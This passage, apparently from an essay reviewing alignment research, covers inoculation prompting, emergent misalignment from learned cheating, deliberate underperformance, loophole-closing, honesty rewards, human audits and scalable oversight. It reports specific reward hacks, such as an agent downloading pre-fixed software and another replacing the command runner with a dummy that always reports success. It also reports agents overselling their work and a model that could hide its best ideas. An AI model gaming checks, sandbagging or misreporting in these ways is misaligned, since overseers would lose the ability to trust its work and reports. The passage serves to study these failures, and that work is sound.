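The danger is that the bad behaviour remains and a reminder of the training can bring it back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, with an instruction that explained the wrong answers. The model seemed fine on unrelated questions without the instruction, but when the instruction was present, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned if it had trained on its own responses and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. In a similar experiment with insecure code, even a harmless instruction to be truth-seeking could bring out the misconduct. These experiments were small and used imitation rather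 than reinforcement learning. Including the reasoning behind the answers in the training data also weakened the effect, so inoculation may work better for Anthropic's models, which reason during training.

Telling a model in advance that cheating is acceptable does not seem to prevent it from becoming misaligned when it learns to cheat. Jose and Stastny trained their model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults in tests. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged, but after learning to cheat it was more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. A developer who relied only on the model's stated opinion would have expected it to be less misaligned.

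According to Greenblatt, inoculation also hasn't stopped agents from overselling their work, and neither has training in good character.

### When training can draw out full effort

Models that cheat are trying to get the reward, but a model could also do worse than it is able to, whether on purpose or not. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith hypothesizes, though he isn't sure, that existing training methods can almost always get a model to do a task it is capable of if people can check whether it has done it.

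He gives the example of a computer that will show a blue banana on its screen only if someone hacks it. The owner doesn't know how to hack the computer but can easily see when the banana appears. Whenever it does, training strengthens whatever the model just did. Training is harder to resist than an ordinary incentive because it acts directly on the model's internal workings. A spy in a laboratory, by contrast, can do good work to keep his job without changing his loyalties.

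If the task is to propose ideas for aligning future AI systems and nobody can tell which ones will work, training can only reward ideas for how good they look. A model could then withhold its best ideas without losing reward, as long as the ones it shared sounded convincing.

Even with a perfect check, training needs some successful attempts to reward. If the model deliberately fails at every attempt to hack the computer, all the scores in a group are zero and GRPO provides no training signal. Carlsmith answers that this would be risky for the model, because it may not know which tasks people can already do. If people can do the task, they can demonstrate it and train the model to imitate them. But this argument relies on the model's uncertainty rather than on the check, so it is weaker for tasks that the model can tell nobody else knows how to do.

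Carlsmith counts a task as checkable if many people could check it at great expense, with help from AI systems. More tasks can therefore become checkable. For example, if developers can get a model to find security holes reliably, they can use it to check software they couldn't check before. But a checker that a language model wrote in a minute often falls well short of this standard. A program that looks for a file with the right name doesn't show that the report inside it is correct.

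### Closing the loopholes

The strongest evidence is for better checkers, at least against cheating. When Jose and Stastny trained the same model on the same problems with the loopholes closed, it didn't develop the wider misconduct. This suggests that preventing the cheating also prevents what would have followed from it.

Finding all the loopholes is harder. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to repair software but instead downloaded a later version that already contained the fix. The developers had another agent look for such exploits, closed the ones it found, and repeated this until the agent found no more. This is a much tougher test than checking that an untouched folder scores zero, but there may still be exploits that the agent missed.

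Yudelson and Ivanov designed some of their tasks so that no single trick would work on all of them, but GPT-OSS found one that did. It replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reports success. Such tricks are easy to recognise once someone sees them, but closing every loophole would not narrow the coverage gap.

### Honest reports and human audits

If agents hide failure because it scores badly, rewarding them for admitting it might help, but it could also encourage them to give up early. None of these studies tests this. As an illustration, suppose success earns 1, and a reviewer catches 60% of false claims of success, which then earn 0. Bluffing earns 0.4 on average, so an honest report of failure has to earn more than that, say 0.5. An agent with a 10% chance of solving the task can then expect 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 if it tries and reports any failure honestly.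 Giving up at once earns 0.5, so even a small penalty for long attempts could make giving up the better choice.

If the reviewer caught 95% of false claims, an honest report would need to earn only a little more than 0.05 to beat a false claim. At 0.1, trying would earn 0.19 and giving up 0.1, so the agent would still have reason to try. Rewarding honesty therefore works best where false claims are already easy to catch. Asking the agent directly takes less effort. Greenblatt's agents usually gave a fair account when he did this, but he warns that any such method works less well once training or repeated selection pushes against it.

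Human audits can find problems that nobody thought to write a check for. If 2% of an agent's passing attempts are cheats, a reader who recognises every cheat has an 87% chance of seeing at least one in a random sample of 100. If the reader recognises only half of them, the chance falls to 63%. An audit of this size can therefore warn a developer that a checker has a common loophole, but it will usually miss rare cheating. If one attempt in a thousand is a cheat, even a reader who recognises every cheat has only about a 10% chance of seeing one. A larger sample doesn't help when the work is persuasive enough to fool every expert who reads it.

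### Beyond what people can check

One hope is that agents will carry good habits over from easier tasks to work that people can't judge directly. An agent that learns to report its failures honestly on software, where developers can catch it lying, might do the same when it writes a research plan. Greenblatt thinks general methods of this kind could solve most of the problem if the agents aren't scheming.

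The evidence so far is mixed. Skills carry over from mathematics to conversation, but what Yudelson and Ivanov's models learned about cheating carried over only partly, and mostly to similar tasks. This limited transfer is good when the habit is bad, but it also gives less reason to hope that an agent that learns to be honest about software will be honest about strategy. None of these experiments tried to teach honesty, however.

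The other hope is scalable oversight, through decomposition or debate. None of these experiments tests debate, but Greenblatt uses a simple form of decomposition. A planning agent splits a project into smaller tasks, reviews each result and reassigns any missing work. He estimates that such measures, together with prompts he tailored to the problem, resolved about 80% of one problem and 50% of another. They required his own judgment to set up, and they made the work slower and more bloated.

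Splitting up the work would probably have exposed the problem with the asynchronous conversion, because one of the smaller tasks would have been to make the program use the new functions, and a reviewer could have checked that. It would have helped less with the failed research projects that Kirgis and colleagues describe, because each experiment could have passed its own review and someone would still have had to decide whether the whole approach was worth continuing.
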